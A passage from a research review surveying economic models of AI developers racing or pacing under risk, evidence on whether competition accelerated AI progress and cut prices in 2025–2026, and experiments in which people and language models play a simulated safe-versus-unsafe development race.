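In the arguments so far, rivalry pushes developers towards either carelessness or care. In several economic models from 2026, it can do either. The firms in these models care only about profit, and whether they race or hold back depends on how likely a disaster is, how much they gain by being early, and how soon they find out what a rival is doing.

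### Releasing now or testing first

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, consider two firms that have each built an AI system and don't know whether it is safe. Each firm can release its system at once, which soon shows everyone whether it is safe, or test it privately for a period and release it only if the test finds nothing wrong. If a released system proves unsafe, the firm withdraws it and pays for part of the damage. A firm that releases a safe system before its rival has a first-mover advantage, meaning that it keeps more than half of the market after the rival arrives.

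Suppose the whole market is worth 100 per period, and each system has a 55% chance of being unsafe. An unsafe system costs its owner 100, or 50 if the owner has only half the market. Suppose also that the private test is perfect, and that the two systems are so alike that both are safe or both are unsafe. On average, releasing at once then earns 45 and costs 55, a loss of 10 that testing would avoid. Two firms that wanted the highest joint profit would both test. The table shows what each firm earns over the two periods under the model's formulas.

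| Share the early firm keeps | Both test | Both release now | Release while the rival tests | Test while the rival releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 22.5 | 17.5 | 14.8 | 20.3 |
| 70% | 22.5 | 17.5 | 21.5 | 13.5 |
| 80% | 22.5 | 17.5 | 26.0 | 9.0 |

If the early firm keeps 80%, the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the other does, each does better by releasing now, so both release and earn 17.5 when they could have earned 22.5 by testing. If the early firm keeps only 55%, each does better by testing, and rivalry does no harm.

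The game in the 70% row is a stag hunt. Each firm prefers to test if its rival tests and to release if its rival releases. Testing is the better choice only if the firm is more than 80% confident that its rival will test. Choi and colleagues attribute premature release in this case to fear of missing out. A firm that releases alone bears the whole expected loss of 10. If its rival also releases, the firm serves half the market and its expected loss falls to 5, and it also avoids arriving late.

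Similar technology makes premature release more likely. Getting ahead of a rival helps a firm only if the rival's system is also safe, since an unsafe one would leave the market anyway. When the systems are alike, both are safe 45% of the time, but if their risks were independent, both would be safe only 20% of the time. In the 80% row, independence would cut the average gain from getting ahead from 13.5 to about 6. That is too little to justify releasing alone, but still enough for both firms to release out of fear of missing out. Variety among developers therefore makes premature release less likely, as well as raising the chance that at least one approach to safety works.

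The size of the first-mover advantage in AI remains uncertain. Choi and colleagues mention that users' prompts and corrections improve a model, that a good internal model speeds up work on the next one, and that people may find it hard to leave an assistant that has learned their habits. They don't estimate how large these effects are. If customers switch as easily as Arbel and Tokson argue, the top row of the table is closer to the truth.

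### Waiting to learn from a rival

When private tests are unreliable, a rival's release can be a better test. Suppose the chance that the systems are unsafe is 60%, the private test detects only three-quarters of unsafe systems, and a firm that releases early keeps 55% of the market. Because the systems are still alike, a firm that waits can learn for certain whether its own system is safe by watching what happens to its rival's customers.

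If both firms release now, each earns 10 on average. If one waits while the other releases, the one that waits earns 18 and the other earns 2. If both wait, each earns about 7. Each firm earns more by waiting whatever the other does, so both wait, although both would earn more if both released. This is another prisoner's dilemma, but this one delays release.

Choi and colleagues call this outcome insufficient entry, meaning too little early release to maximize the firms' joint profit. But they find that when the possible damage to society is large enough and the two periods matter about equally, society does best if neither firm releases early. In that case, the public benefits when each firm holds back in the hope that the other will take the risk.

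This kind of free-riding can happen only if a failure is visible and the firm can withdraw the system afterwards. If the firm can't withdraw a harmful system, early release has no value to the firm as an experiment.

### How the outcome changes as the risk rises

Choi and colleagues examine what happens as the technology becomes riskier, for a firm that would lose one period's profit if its system proved unsafe. If an early firm keeps 80% of the market, their formulas give the following ranges.

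| Chance that a system is unsafe | Effect of rivalry on early release |
|---|---|
| Below 50% | None: both release at once, as they would if they acted jointly |
| 50% to 62% | Can cause premature release |
| 62% to 73% | Can cause too little early release for the firms' joint profit |
| Above 73% | None: neither releases early |

In the two middle ranges, the problem arises only for some combinations of test accuracy and similarity. The boundaries assume that when two equilibria exist, the firms settle on the one that is better for both. Without that assumption, fear of missing out can cause premature release at higher levels of risk too.

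The percentages are high because the firm has little to lose. A firm that would lose nine times its profit for the period stops gaining from an immediate release, considered on its own, once the risk passes 10%.

Early release can still be unsafe below 50%, where rivalry has no effect, because even a monopolist releases too early if it bears too little of the damage. In the model, a monopolist's timing is right for society when its share of the damage equals its share of the benefits. For example, if customers gain three times as much as the firm earns in profit, the firm should pay for a quarter of the damage. Liability set this way also makes the two firms' joint interest match society's, but each firm still has a reason to get ahead of the other.

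### How far rivals go before stopping

Developers also decide how advanced a system to build. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, two firms advance at the same speed until each chooses to stop. Stopping is permanent, on the assumption that rebuilding teams and infrastructure would cost too much. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. The chance of disaster depends only on the more advanced firm, and a disaster ends both firms' profits for good. There is no further risk of disaster once both firms have stopped.

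If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, the race always ends between two limits. The lower limit is where a firm would stop if its rival had never started. The upper limit is where a firm would stop if it kept wrongly believing that its rival was about to stop. Such a firm expects to pull ahead, so it overestimates what it will gain by going on, but beyond the upper limit even that gain is too small to justify the danger. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see it stop and will have no reason to continue alone.

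The upper limit is not necessarily safe. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the hazard rate starts at 0.2 a year and grows by a factor of about 1.5 each year. Advancing raises a firm's profit at a rate of 30% a year by enlarging the prize. When the firms are level, it adds another 50% a year by taking customers from the rival. The last column of the table follows from their formula for the hazard.

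| Where the firms stop | Years of development | Chance of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|
| Where a binding agreement to stop together would be best for both | 1.0 | 22% |
| Lower limit | 1.9 | 44% |
| Upper limit | 3.5 | 78% |

With these numbers, at least one equilibrium takes both firms to the upper limit. Both are rational and fully informed, and they know that disaster would ruin them both, yet they run more than three times the risk they would have agreed to. The 50% gain from taking customers accounts for the difference between the first and last rows. If both firms advance, neither takes any customers, but each keeps going because it would take the other's customers if the other stopped.

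More danger at every stage brings both limits closer. A greater reward for being ahead of the rival moves the upper limit further away.

### Racing and pacing

Gan briefly describes a later model by the same two economists, in which the firms choose their speed instead of only whether to stop. Development is safe below a threshold that rises steadily as researchers learn to control more capable systems. If either firm goes above the threshold, both face a risk of disaster. The firms can race, or pace themselves by advancing together only as fast as the threshold rises.

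Let full speed be 1 and let the threshold rise at speed *g*, which is less than 1. Each unit of a firm's own capability raises its profit at a rate *a*, and each unit of its rival's lowers it at a rate *b*. If both firms race, their profits grow at the rate *a* − *b*, but they risk losing everything at a constant hazard rate *h*. If both pace themselves, their profits grow at only *g*(*a* − *b*), without the danger. For firms that start at the threshold with a profit of 1 a year and discount the future at a rate *r*, the average values are

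racing: 1 / (*r* + *h* − (*a* − *b*))

pacing: 1 / (*r* − *g*(*a* − *b*))

Pacing is at least as good as racing when the hazard rate *h* is at least (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*). For example, if *g* is 0.5 and *a* − *b* is 0.2, *h* has to be at least 0.1 a year. Racing makes profits grow at 20% a year instead of 10%, but the extra 10 points are not worth a yearly risk of about 10% of losing everything.

This calculation compares two things the firms might do together, so it does not by itself determine what each will do alone. It shows the point at which pacing becomes possible, but racing can remain an equilibrium well beyond that point. Racing stops being an equilibrium only when *h* is above (1 − *g*)*a*, which is 0.25 a year if *a* is 0.5 and *b* is 0.3.

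| Hazard rate per year | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | Only racing |
| 0.1 to 0.25 | Both racing and pacing |
| Above 0.25 | Only pacing |

Above 0.25, a firm that is ahead does better by slowing to the threshold even if its rival keeps racing. Until the rival catches up, slowing reduces the leader's growth by (1 − *g*)*a* and removes a danger of *h*. In the middle range, slowing benefits the firms only if both do it, so they are again in a stag hunt.

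More surprisingly, the model has no range in which both firms would prefer pacing but are bound to race. Below 0.1 they race because both prefer it, and above 0.1 they can sustain pacing because a firm that speeds up provokes a race it likes less. The prisoner's dilemma disappears because each firm sees the other speed up and can respond immediately. (Outsiders may still have good reason to object to the race below 0.1.)

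Faster progress in safety makes pacing more attractive, because the firms give up less growth. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, pacing becomes possible at a hazard rate of 0.04 and racing stops being an equilibrium above 0.1. Safety research that every developer can use may therefore help them cooperate as well as making their systems safer.

The firms can also wait too long to slow down. If they are already above the threshold, they have to pause completely while safety catches up, and the danger continues during the pause. With a hazard rate of 0.2 and a discount rate of 30%, two evenly matched firms prefer pausing to racing only if the pause would last less than about 1.6 years. Firms that would have paced themselves from the start may therefore race once their capabilities are far enough ahead of what they can control.

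### Hidden progress and slow news

AI developers can see the systems their rivals release, but not the ones their rivals keep private. Suppose that in the pacing model, a new system stays hidden for a fixed time before its release. A firm can then race in secret for that long. By the time its rival notices, the firm has a lead that the rival can't close, because both have the same top speed.

This brings the prisoner's dilemma back. With the numbers above and a hazard rate of 0.12, pacing holds only if systems stay hidden for less than about eight months. With a hazard rate of 0.2, it holds if they stay hidden for up to about 4.6 years, because racing in secret is too dangerous to be worth much. At 0.25 or above, pacing can hold however long systems stay hidden. Secrecy therefore matters most when the danger is just large enough to make pacing worthwhile. A firm could shorten the time its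 systems stay hidden by letting outside evaluators report on them before release.

A firm may also be slow to learn that a rival has slowed down. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model a firm that learns of its rival's decision to stop only after a random delay. During the delay, the firm that stopped loses customers to a rival that is still improving, and it remains exposed to the danger the rival creates. If the delay is long enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, and disaster is certain.

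In a simple version with a constant hazard rate, this happens when the average delay is longer than (*h* − *a* + *b*) / (*ra*). With a hazard rate of 1 a year, *a* at 0.5, *b* at 0.25 and a discount rate of 10%, the limit is 15 years, which real firms would easily stay within. If the hazard rate is 0.55 and the discount rate 30%, the limit falls to two years. Firms can therefore tolerate longer delays when they are more patient and the danger is greater.

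Quicker news ensures that the race ends, but it creates a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to give up. Each firm wants both to stop but would rather stop second, because the second firm gains a little ground before it hears that the first has stopped. The firms therefore overshoot the upper limit. When news is fast enough, the average overshoot is roughly proportional to the delay, so cutting the delay from six months to three would roughly halve the overshoot.

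These results seem to conflict with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information about rivals can make a race more dangerous, but the teams in Armstrong's model choose their safety level once and can't react to one another. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, information helps because a firm that slows down can expect its rival to notice and follow, and one that speeds up can expect to be caught.

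### Distrust

A firm may also suspect that its rival would never stop, however great the danger. Fudenberg and Koh model this by giving each rival some chance of being this irrational. A firm that stops while such a rival continues loses business and is still exposed to the disaster.

If two rational firms have too little confidence in each other, they race until disaster strikes, even though each would have stopped if it had been sure of the other. With somewhat more confidence, both firms stopping at once and both racing forever may be equilibria. With enough confidence, a firm is willing to stop first, and two rational firms become less likely to race forever as their confidence grows.

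Faster news does not always help. In the next table, which uses Fudenberg and Koh's illustrative numbers with a hazard rate of 1 a year, each firm believes there is only a 9% chance that the other is rational.

| Average delay before a stop becomes known | What two rational firms do |
|---|---|
| Three years | May both stop at once, or may race forever |
| One year | Always race forever |
| Three months | Race forever with a probability of at most 46% |

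If it takes three years for a firm to learn that its rival has stopped, a firm that waits for proof will probably be ruined first, so it may as well stop at the agreed time. If it takes one year, waiting is less dangerous and each firm would rather wait for the other, so neither stops. If it takes three months, a firm can stop first and expect a rational rival to follow before much damage is done. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore undo an agreement to stop, while a larger improvement would make the agreement unnecessary.

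So little confidence is enough only because the danger is extreme, with two racing firms lasting a year on average. A smaller danger would require more confidence. The model also leaves out ways for a firm to show that it is willing to stop, such as opening its laboratories to inspection before anyone has to decide. If Zarkesh is right that Anthropic distrusts its competitors, the low-confidence case deserves particular attention.

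### More than two firms

All three models assume two firms, while at least four companies lead AI development and several more are close behind. The upper limit in *Racing to Ruin* still holds with more than two firms if every firm sees every decision. A firm that stops knows the others will see it stop, and it can work out that the next firm will stop too, and so on until only one firm is left, which has no reason to continue. But this requires every firm to trust the whole chain of reasoning, which is harder with more rivals, as in the stag hunt.

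More firms could also strengthen the fear of missing out. In Choi and colleagues' model, two firms that both release unsafe systems split the loss. If four firms split it in the same way, each would lose even less by joining a premature release.

Gan's model gives another reason for caution, because each developer takes into account a smaller share of the danger as the number of developers grows. Each therefore demands a greater reduction in danger before it will accept another month's delay. If one developer slows to the pace that would be best for all of them, its rivals slow only part of the way to that pace. But the developers in the model choose a fixed level of effort and never react to each other's later moves, so the model leaves out the threat of renewed racing that sustains pacing between two firms.

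### An unknown danger

The firms in these models know how dangerous their technology is, or at least agree on the odds, but AI developers do neither. Suppose one firm in the pacing model believes the hazard rate is 0.05 and its rival believes it is 0.2. The first firm would race even if it were certain that the rival would slow down. The rival might warn it that the hazard is higher, but the first firm has reason to suspect that a competitor's warnings are self-serving.

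Developers also don't know how fast safety research will progress. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, considers rules meant to guarantee both a limit on the monthly risk of catastrophe and a latest date for continuing development. Meeting the risk limit requires a certain amount of safety knowledge, so a regulator can guarantee both only if it knows the minimum productivity of future safety research. The same uncertainty would make it hard for two firms to pace themselves, since neither could be sure where the safety threshold was.

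The danger may also continue after development stops, for example if criminals keep misusing a finished system. Fudenberg and Koh find that if the danger persists after both firms stop, its growth restrains them, but a higher level of danger at every stage makes them race for longer, because a firm that already expects to lose everything has little left to protect. In their example with the three stopping points, lasting danger would remove the upper limit altogether, because the profits of the firm that expects its rival to stop would grow at 80% a year, while the proportional loss from the added danger could never exceed 40% a year.

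Fudenberg and Koh also note that the upper limit holds only if firms stop permanently. If firms could start again, the threat of renewed racing could keep them racing beyond the limit or persuade them to stop much earlier.

### Disasters that spare the firms

In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, a disaster ends every firm's profits, so the firms have a selfish reason to prevent it. This assumption fits human extinction or a public backlash that closes the whole industry, but not a cyberattack on a hospital as well, because the developer whose model the attackers used may lose a few customers and carry on.

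Choi and colleagues allow for this by making a firm pay only part of the damage. A similar adjustment shows how much it matters for pacing. Suppose the hazard rate is 0.2 a year, but one disaster in four ruins the firms and the other three harm only outsiders. A firm that cares only about profit then treats the hazard rate as 0.05.

A firm that also cares about outsiders might still count the full 0.2. Anthropic's legal duty to weigh other people's interests could have this effect, if the company acts on it and believes its rivals would do the same. But if both firms count only 0.05, they are below the 0.1 at which pacing becomes possible, so racing is the only equilibrium. With the same total danger, they could have paced themselves if all of it had fallen on them.

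## Whether competition has sped up AI progress

Most models of AI competition assume that rivals speed one another up. AI developers moved fast in 2025 and 2026, and several of the leading ones were closely matched, but it is much harder to tell whether close competition caused the speed.

### Releases and changes of lead

*Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, lists 338 releases of frontier and major open-weight models between January 2025 and October 2026, or about 15 a month. Anthropic released five versions of its large model Claude Opus within eight months: 4.6 in February 2026, 4.7 in April, 4.8 in May, 5 in July and 5.5 in September.

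*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) measures the time between a developer's advances on benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI models, rather than the time between releases, which may bring little improvement. For five leading developers, the typical gap between advances ranged from 2.6 to 4.75 months, and OpenAI and Anthropic were the fastest.

Releases also come in clusters. Four developers released major models in the 25 days from November 17 to December 11, 2025, and Anthropic and OpenAI released new models within minutes of each other on February 5, 2026, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

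Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. The table lists the models that set a new record on it between August 2025 and April 2026, excluding the more expensive "Pro" versions.

| Release date | Model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 7, 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | 150.0 |
| November 18, 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | 153.5 |
| December 11, 2025 | GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 153.7 |
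| February 5, 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 155.9 |
| February 19, 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google DeepMind | 156.6 |
| April 23, 2026 | GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 158.2 |

The lead changed four times in just over five months. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, at 155.3, would have taken it on February 5 if OpenAI had not released GPT-5.3 Codex the same day. But these differences are tiny, and Epoch AI's error range for both Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 is about 151 to 161, so the lead may not really have changed in December.

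AI developers used to hold the lead for longer. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 each stayed the best model for about a year. From around April 2024, other developers began to take the lead, usually by a small margin and for a short time. This alone doesn't mean that progress got faster. Two developers improving at the same rate can swap the lead once a year or every month, depending on how often they release models.

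The best scores did start to rise faster, however. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, and 15 months later Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the best models at the time, scored 130. GPT-5 scored 20 points higher after another 14 months, and by November 2026 the two best models had reached about 174. Demirer and colleagues warn that on a similar index, a point at the bottom of the scale may not represent the same improvement as a point at the top. Still, AI progress seems to have sped up at about the time OpenAI lost its long lead. Reasoning models also arrived during this period, so this new method, rather than competition, could explain the speedup.

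### Falling prices

Demirer and colleagues studied OpenRouter, a marketplace through which businesses buy access to hundreds of models. They found that by late 2025, the price of matching the best performance available in 2023 had fallen about a thousandfold. Epoch AI had earlier found that the price of a given level of performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the task.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the cost of reaching a given level of performance fell more slowly, by 5 to 10 times a year, between April 2024 and November 2025. They measured the cost of running a whole benchmark, which accounts for newer models often writing much more text to reach an answer. Over the same period, the cost of running the top-scoring model on these benchmarks rose by 3 to 18 times a year.

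Gundlach and colleagues also estimated how much of the fall in prices competition caused. Anyone with enough chips can sell access to an open-weight model, so its price should stay close to the cost of running it. If prices across all models fall faster than those of open-weight models, the difference may be due to competition reducing profit margins on closed models. The table shows the annual fall in price for two benchmarks, one of graduate-level science questions and one of competition mathematics.

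| | Science questions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 5.3 times | 11.7 times |
| Open-weight models only | 4.6 times | 4.7 times |
| Part due to smaller margins | 1.15 times | 2.5 times |
| Part due to better hardware | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| Part due to better methods | 3.2 times | 3.3 times |

The last three rows multiply to give the first. On a logarithmic scale, where their contributions add up, smaller margins account for about 9% of the fall for science questions and 37% for mathematics. These estimates are so uncertain that the true contribution could be zero. They also exclude any gain from competition leading developers to find better methods sooner, which is the effect that matters most here and would be included in the last row.

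Developers of closed models rarely cut the price of an existing model. Demirer and colleagues found that sellers changed the price of a closed model in 1.8% of weeks, compared with 5.5% for open-weight models. Closed-model developers often compete by releasing a better model at the old price. This is closer than a price war to the kind of competition Schumpeter cared about.

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) makes a stronger claim for competition. It finds that prices began falling faster in May 2024 and calls the period that followed "competition-driven", because DeepSeek had just entered the market with a very cheap model. But OpenAI released GPT-4o the same month, which matched GPT-4's performance at a sixth of the price, and a better method could have made that possible without any rival. Du also had only 62 prices and picked the date where the change looked strongest, which makes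 a chance result more likely.

Du's other figures don't fit the claim very well. A standard measure of market concentration, which is 10,000 for a monopoly, fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, equivalent to going from about two equal firms to about five. Yet Du's measure of productivity quadrupled during 2024 and then rose by less than 4% the following year, while concentration kept falling.

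### How far open-weight models trail

The gap between open-weight and closed models shows how quickly others can match the leaders. On its index, Epoch AI found an average gap of four months, or 8 points, in the first part of 2026. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months. In June 2026, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier on Artificial Analysis's index, according to yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*

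Other tests show a longer gap. In hacking ability, the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The British government's AI testing institute had put the gap at four to seven months that summer, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). *How far behind are open models* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can tune their models to public questions, so the longer figure may be more accurate.

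### Other causes of the pace

Computing power grew rapidly over the same period. New AI computing capacity doubles every nine months worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. AI also began to contribute to its own development. OpenAI described GPT-5.3 Codex as its first model "that was instrumental in creating itself". Either change could have sped up progress even with only one developer.

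Developers buy chips partly to beat one another, so competition may have sped up progress by increasing computing power. Researchers who compared only periods with equal computing power would miss this effect. But if they ignored computing power, they would credit competition with gains from better chips, which a monopolist would have bought too.

Gan's model can't show whether competition has sped up AI progress, because it assumes that the race takes 18 months, and a monopolist might not take the 69 months that developers take under a common rule. By Gan's formula, developers would have to cut the share of computing power they use to make models more capable from 50% to less than 0.1% to slow down that much.

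The same formula suggests that smaller changes in effort matter less than one might expect. Cutting the share that developers spend on research from 50% to 25% would lengthen the period only from 18 months to 22, because total computing power keeps growing and quadrupling it only doubles the speed of research. So if competition doubled that share, it would shorten the period by less than a fifth. Competition could have a larger effect if it also led developers to buy more chips, a possibility the model leaves out.

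### The entry of DeepSeek

The best way to separate these causes would be to study an event that suddenly increased competition and changed nothing else. DeepSeek's release of its R1 model in January 2025 is the obvious candidate, because few people expected a little-known Chinese company to come so close to the leaders. No published study appears to use this event, or the timing of any other rival's release, to measure how much competition speeds up developers.

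The closest studies measure how new models affected share prices and customers' choices, not whether competition sped up AI progress. *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* (Zhao, 2025) examines how DeepSeek's release affected companies that use AI. The shares of American companies with the most exposure to it gained 1.2% relative to those with the least. Demirer and colleagues found that Anthropic's new Sonnet models mostly took customers from older Sonnet models, while some successful models from Google and xAI took few customers from any other model at first.

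*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compares R1 with Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026. Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, lost 17% of its market value around R1's release because investors thought cheaper models would reduce demand for chips. Demand rose instead, and Nvidia's quarterly revenue grew from $44 billion in early 2025 to $82 billion a year later. Taboga does not claim that either release caused the share price movements, since a lot of other news came out on the same days.

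*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) models two firms that improve their systems over time, where whichever releases first gets more of the market. In the model, each firm releases earlier than a monopolist would because it fears the other will release first, and adding more rivals makes them release even earlier. The model predicts that releases will cluster and that developers will speed up when a new rival enters. Qi supports these predictions with examples, such as the releases of November 2025, but doesn't test whether so many would have fallen close together by chance. Releases might also cluster because developers receive the same new chips at the same time and so finish their systems at the same time.

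Qi's model is also about when firms release a system, not how fast they can build one. OpenAI first presented o3 in December 2024, a month before DeepSeek's R1 came out, but didn't release it until April 2025. It scored 147 on Epoch AI's index at release, 5 points above the best model of February, and going by the release date alone, that gain could look like a response to DeepSeek. Taboga writes that American developers responded to Kimi K3 with rapid releases, but a developer that can respond within days must have already done most of the work.

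A rival can also change what a developer works on. According to Qi, OpenAI's chief executive declared a "Code Red" in December 2025 after Google's Gemini overtook ChatGPT on important benchmarks, and moved resources away from other planned products. This is good evidence that competition sped up one product, but the others were presumably delayed, so the effect on overall progress could be smaller.

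### Short leads and growing investment

The inverted-U theory predicts that close rivals will work hard to get ahead, and the AI industry fits this prediction. The leading developers release models often, and progress was slower while OpenAI was well ahead. However, this is only one industry in which the lead has changed once, and its computing power grew throughout, which could also explain the faster progress.

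Schumpeter's theory seems to fit less well, since the protection from imitators that he thought necessary lasts only a few months in AI. Yet Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing power in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

A short lead may be enough if the market is large. At its late November 2026 rate, Anthropic takes in about $27 billion in revenue every four months, roughly twice what it spends on computing power. It also wouldn't lose all its customers as soon as a rival caught up. In 2025, open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models of similar ability, but Demirer and colleagues found that the open-weight share of use on OpenRouter never reached 30%. Taboga's explanation is that customers also pay for reliability, security and tools built around a model, and that switching models takes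 work.

That loyalty has limits. By July 2026, the closed models of the four largest American developers had only 23% of OpenRouter's traffic, down from 64% when R1 came out. But total traffic had grown so much that their own had still risen nearly fortyfold. (OpenRouter's customers are mostly young software companies that can switch easily, so the four developers probably kept more of the wider market.)

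Imitators may also find the newest models harder to copy. They can copy a model through distillation, or training their own model on its answers. In February 2026, Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for distillation. The accusations remain disputed. Taboga explains that copied behavior tends to break down on long tasks. If a copy has a 1% chance of departing from the original at each step, it has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 steps, and it may not have learned how to recover. According to Tufts University's *Faculty & Staff Media*, DeepSeek wrote in December 2025 that closed models were improving faster than open ones, partly because open developers had fewer chips.

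So the growth in spending doesn't refute Schumpeter. Developers still have some of the temporary protection he described, and investors are paying for profits they expect. If rivals keep catching up within months and those profits don't arrive, investment could fall.

### Whether rivals try different ideas

Competition may speed up progress more if rivals try different ideas than if they all repeat the same work. AI developers seem to adopt the same methods once someone has shown that those methods work. After OpenAI's o1 produced a large jump in scores, several other developers released reasoning models that improved on it in smaller steps.

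Another widely adopted method is the mixture of experts, which divides a model into many parts and uses only a few of them at a time. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion at each step. Gundlach and colleagues found that many of the open-weight models with the best performance for their price now use this method, though these models are also newer and may benefit from other improvements.

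DeepSeek's efficiency is some evidence that competition can produce variety too. American export controls limited its access to chips, so it had more reason than its rivals to look for ways to use fewer. Products also differ more than their benchmark scores suggest. Demirer and colleagues found that no model led in every use, and that customers with different tasks often chose different models of similar ability. A developer can therefore win customers by specializing.

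Competition may also discourage unusual ideas, because a developer that spends a year on one without success could end up several releases behind. Developers keep much of their research secret, so outsiders can see which methods succeeded but not how many others each company abandoned or considered too risky to try.

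## What experiments and other industries show about risk-taking under competition

AI developers rarely say which tests they shortened or skipped to keep up with a rival, so outsiders can't easily measure how competition affects safety effort. Researchers have better data from laboratory games and from industries with records of both quality and the number of competitors.

### People in a simulated AI race

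Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired strangers online to run companies racing against each other. The game is a short version of the race with SAFE and UNSAFE choices that Han and colleagues had modelled. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved their company 1 step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

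Players also earned a few points each round, and more if they chose Unsafe. But a winner or tied player could lose everything they had earned in the race to a setback. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of losing everything.

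The table shows the average payoffs under these rules for players who make the same choice in every round.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

With a maximum risk of 10%, two Unsafe players do slightly better than two Safe ones, so there is no dilemma. With the higher maximums, two players who could only choose Safe every round or Unsafe every round would be in a stag hunt. The real players could mix their choices. Against a rival who always chose Safe, one Unsafe choice in nine rounds was enough to win the whole prize, and even with a maximum of 90%, the chance of a setback from that choice was only 10%.

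The data did not support the main predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. They expected participants to be more careful with a maximum risk of 90% than with 60%, but both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time. They also expected people who took bigger gambles in a separate task to choose Unsafe more often, but found no such link. They later added the group with a 10% maximum, which chose Unsafe 64% of the time. So participants did respond to risk, but not to the difference between 60% and 90%. One possible reason is that an occasional Unsafe choice was a good bet in both of those groups.

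Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices by 338 participants. When a participant had last chosen Safe and the rival had chosen Unsafe, the odds that the participant would now choose Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high as when both had chosen Safe, which would raise a 50% chance to about 65%. In the type of model they had preregistered, the effect was weaker, at about 1.3 times the odds, and just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

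The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the study's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a participant was behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis excluded participants' first choices. Among participants who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, those who were ahead were instead estimated to be slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. Searching for patterns after the main predictions have failed also makes chance findings more likely.

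A more basic limitation is that the amount of competition never varied. Every participant had one rival and could win the same prize, so the experiment shows how people behave during a race but not whether they would have been more careful without one. A comparison group with no prize for finishing first could have helped answer that question.

In this experiment, the risk also fell only on the person who chose Unsafe, and only if that person won or tied. Careless AI development can harm rivals and outsiders too. People might be more careful if their mistakes would hurt others, or less careful if they bore only part of the harm themselves, but the experiment didn't test either possibility.

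### Language models in the same race

Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same game, each against itself. Over the first five rounds, people had chosen Unsafe 56% of the time. The models' rates ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 were among the more careful, at 22% and 33%.

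Each model also behaved more uniformly than people did. A clustering program sorted the players' first five rounds into eleven common patterns. People showed all eleven, while Claude Opus 5 showed only two, both beginning with each player choosing Safe.

The models differed in how they responded to risk. GPT-5-nano rarely chose Unsafe at any level of risk. Gemini 3 Flash always chose Unsafe when the maximum risk was 10%, and still did 54% of the time when it was 90%. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest, and its overall rate of a third suggests that it mostly chose Safe at 60% too. According to the table above, this is the best policy for two players who always act alike. But a model playing against itself has an opponent that reasons the same way, so choosing Safe in that setting is poor evidence that it would do the same against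 a reckless opponent.

People's choices also fit the theory poorly. Pham and colleagues report that a model of the game in which players imitate successful strategies predicts 98% Unsafe choices at a maximum risk of 60%, but only 2% at 90%. The share of Unsafe choices among people stayed at 56%.

Changing the description of a company's executive from the most cautious to the boldest raised the language models' rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Two OpenAI models also played races with three to five companies. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three companies, 27% with four and 22% with five, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84% and 87%. These results don't show the steady increase that Han and colleagues' model would lead us to expect, but adding companies also changed the payoffs and the instructions.

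Pham and colleagues report no comprehension test for the seven models they compared with people, so it isn't clear how well those models understood the race. They did test an older and smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time.

### Scientists racing to publish

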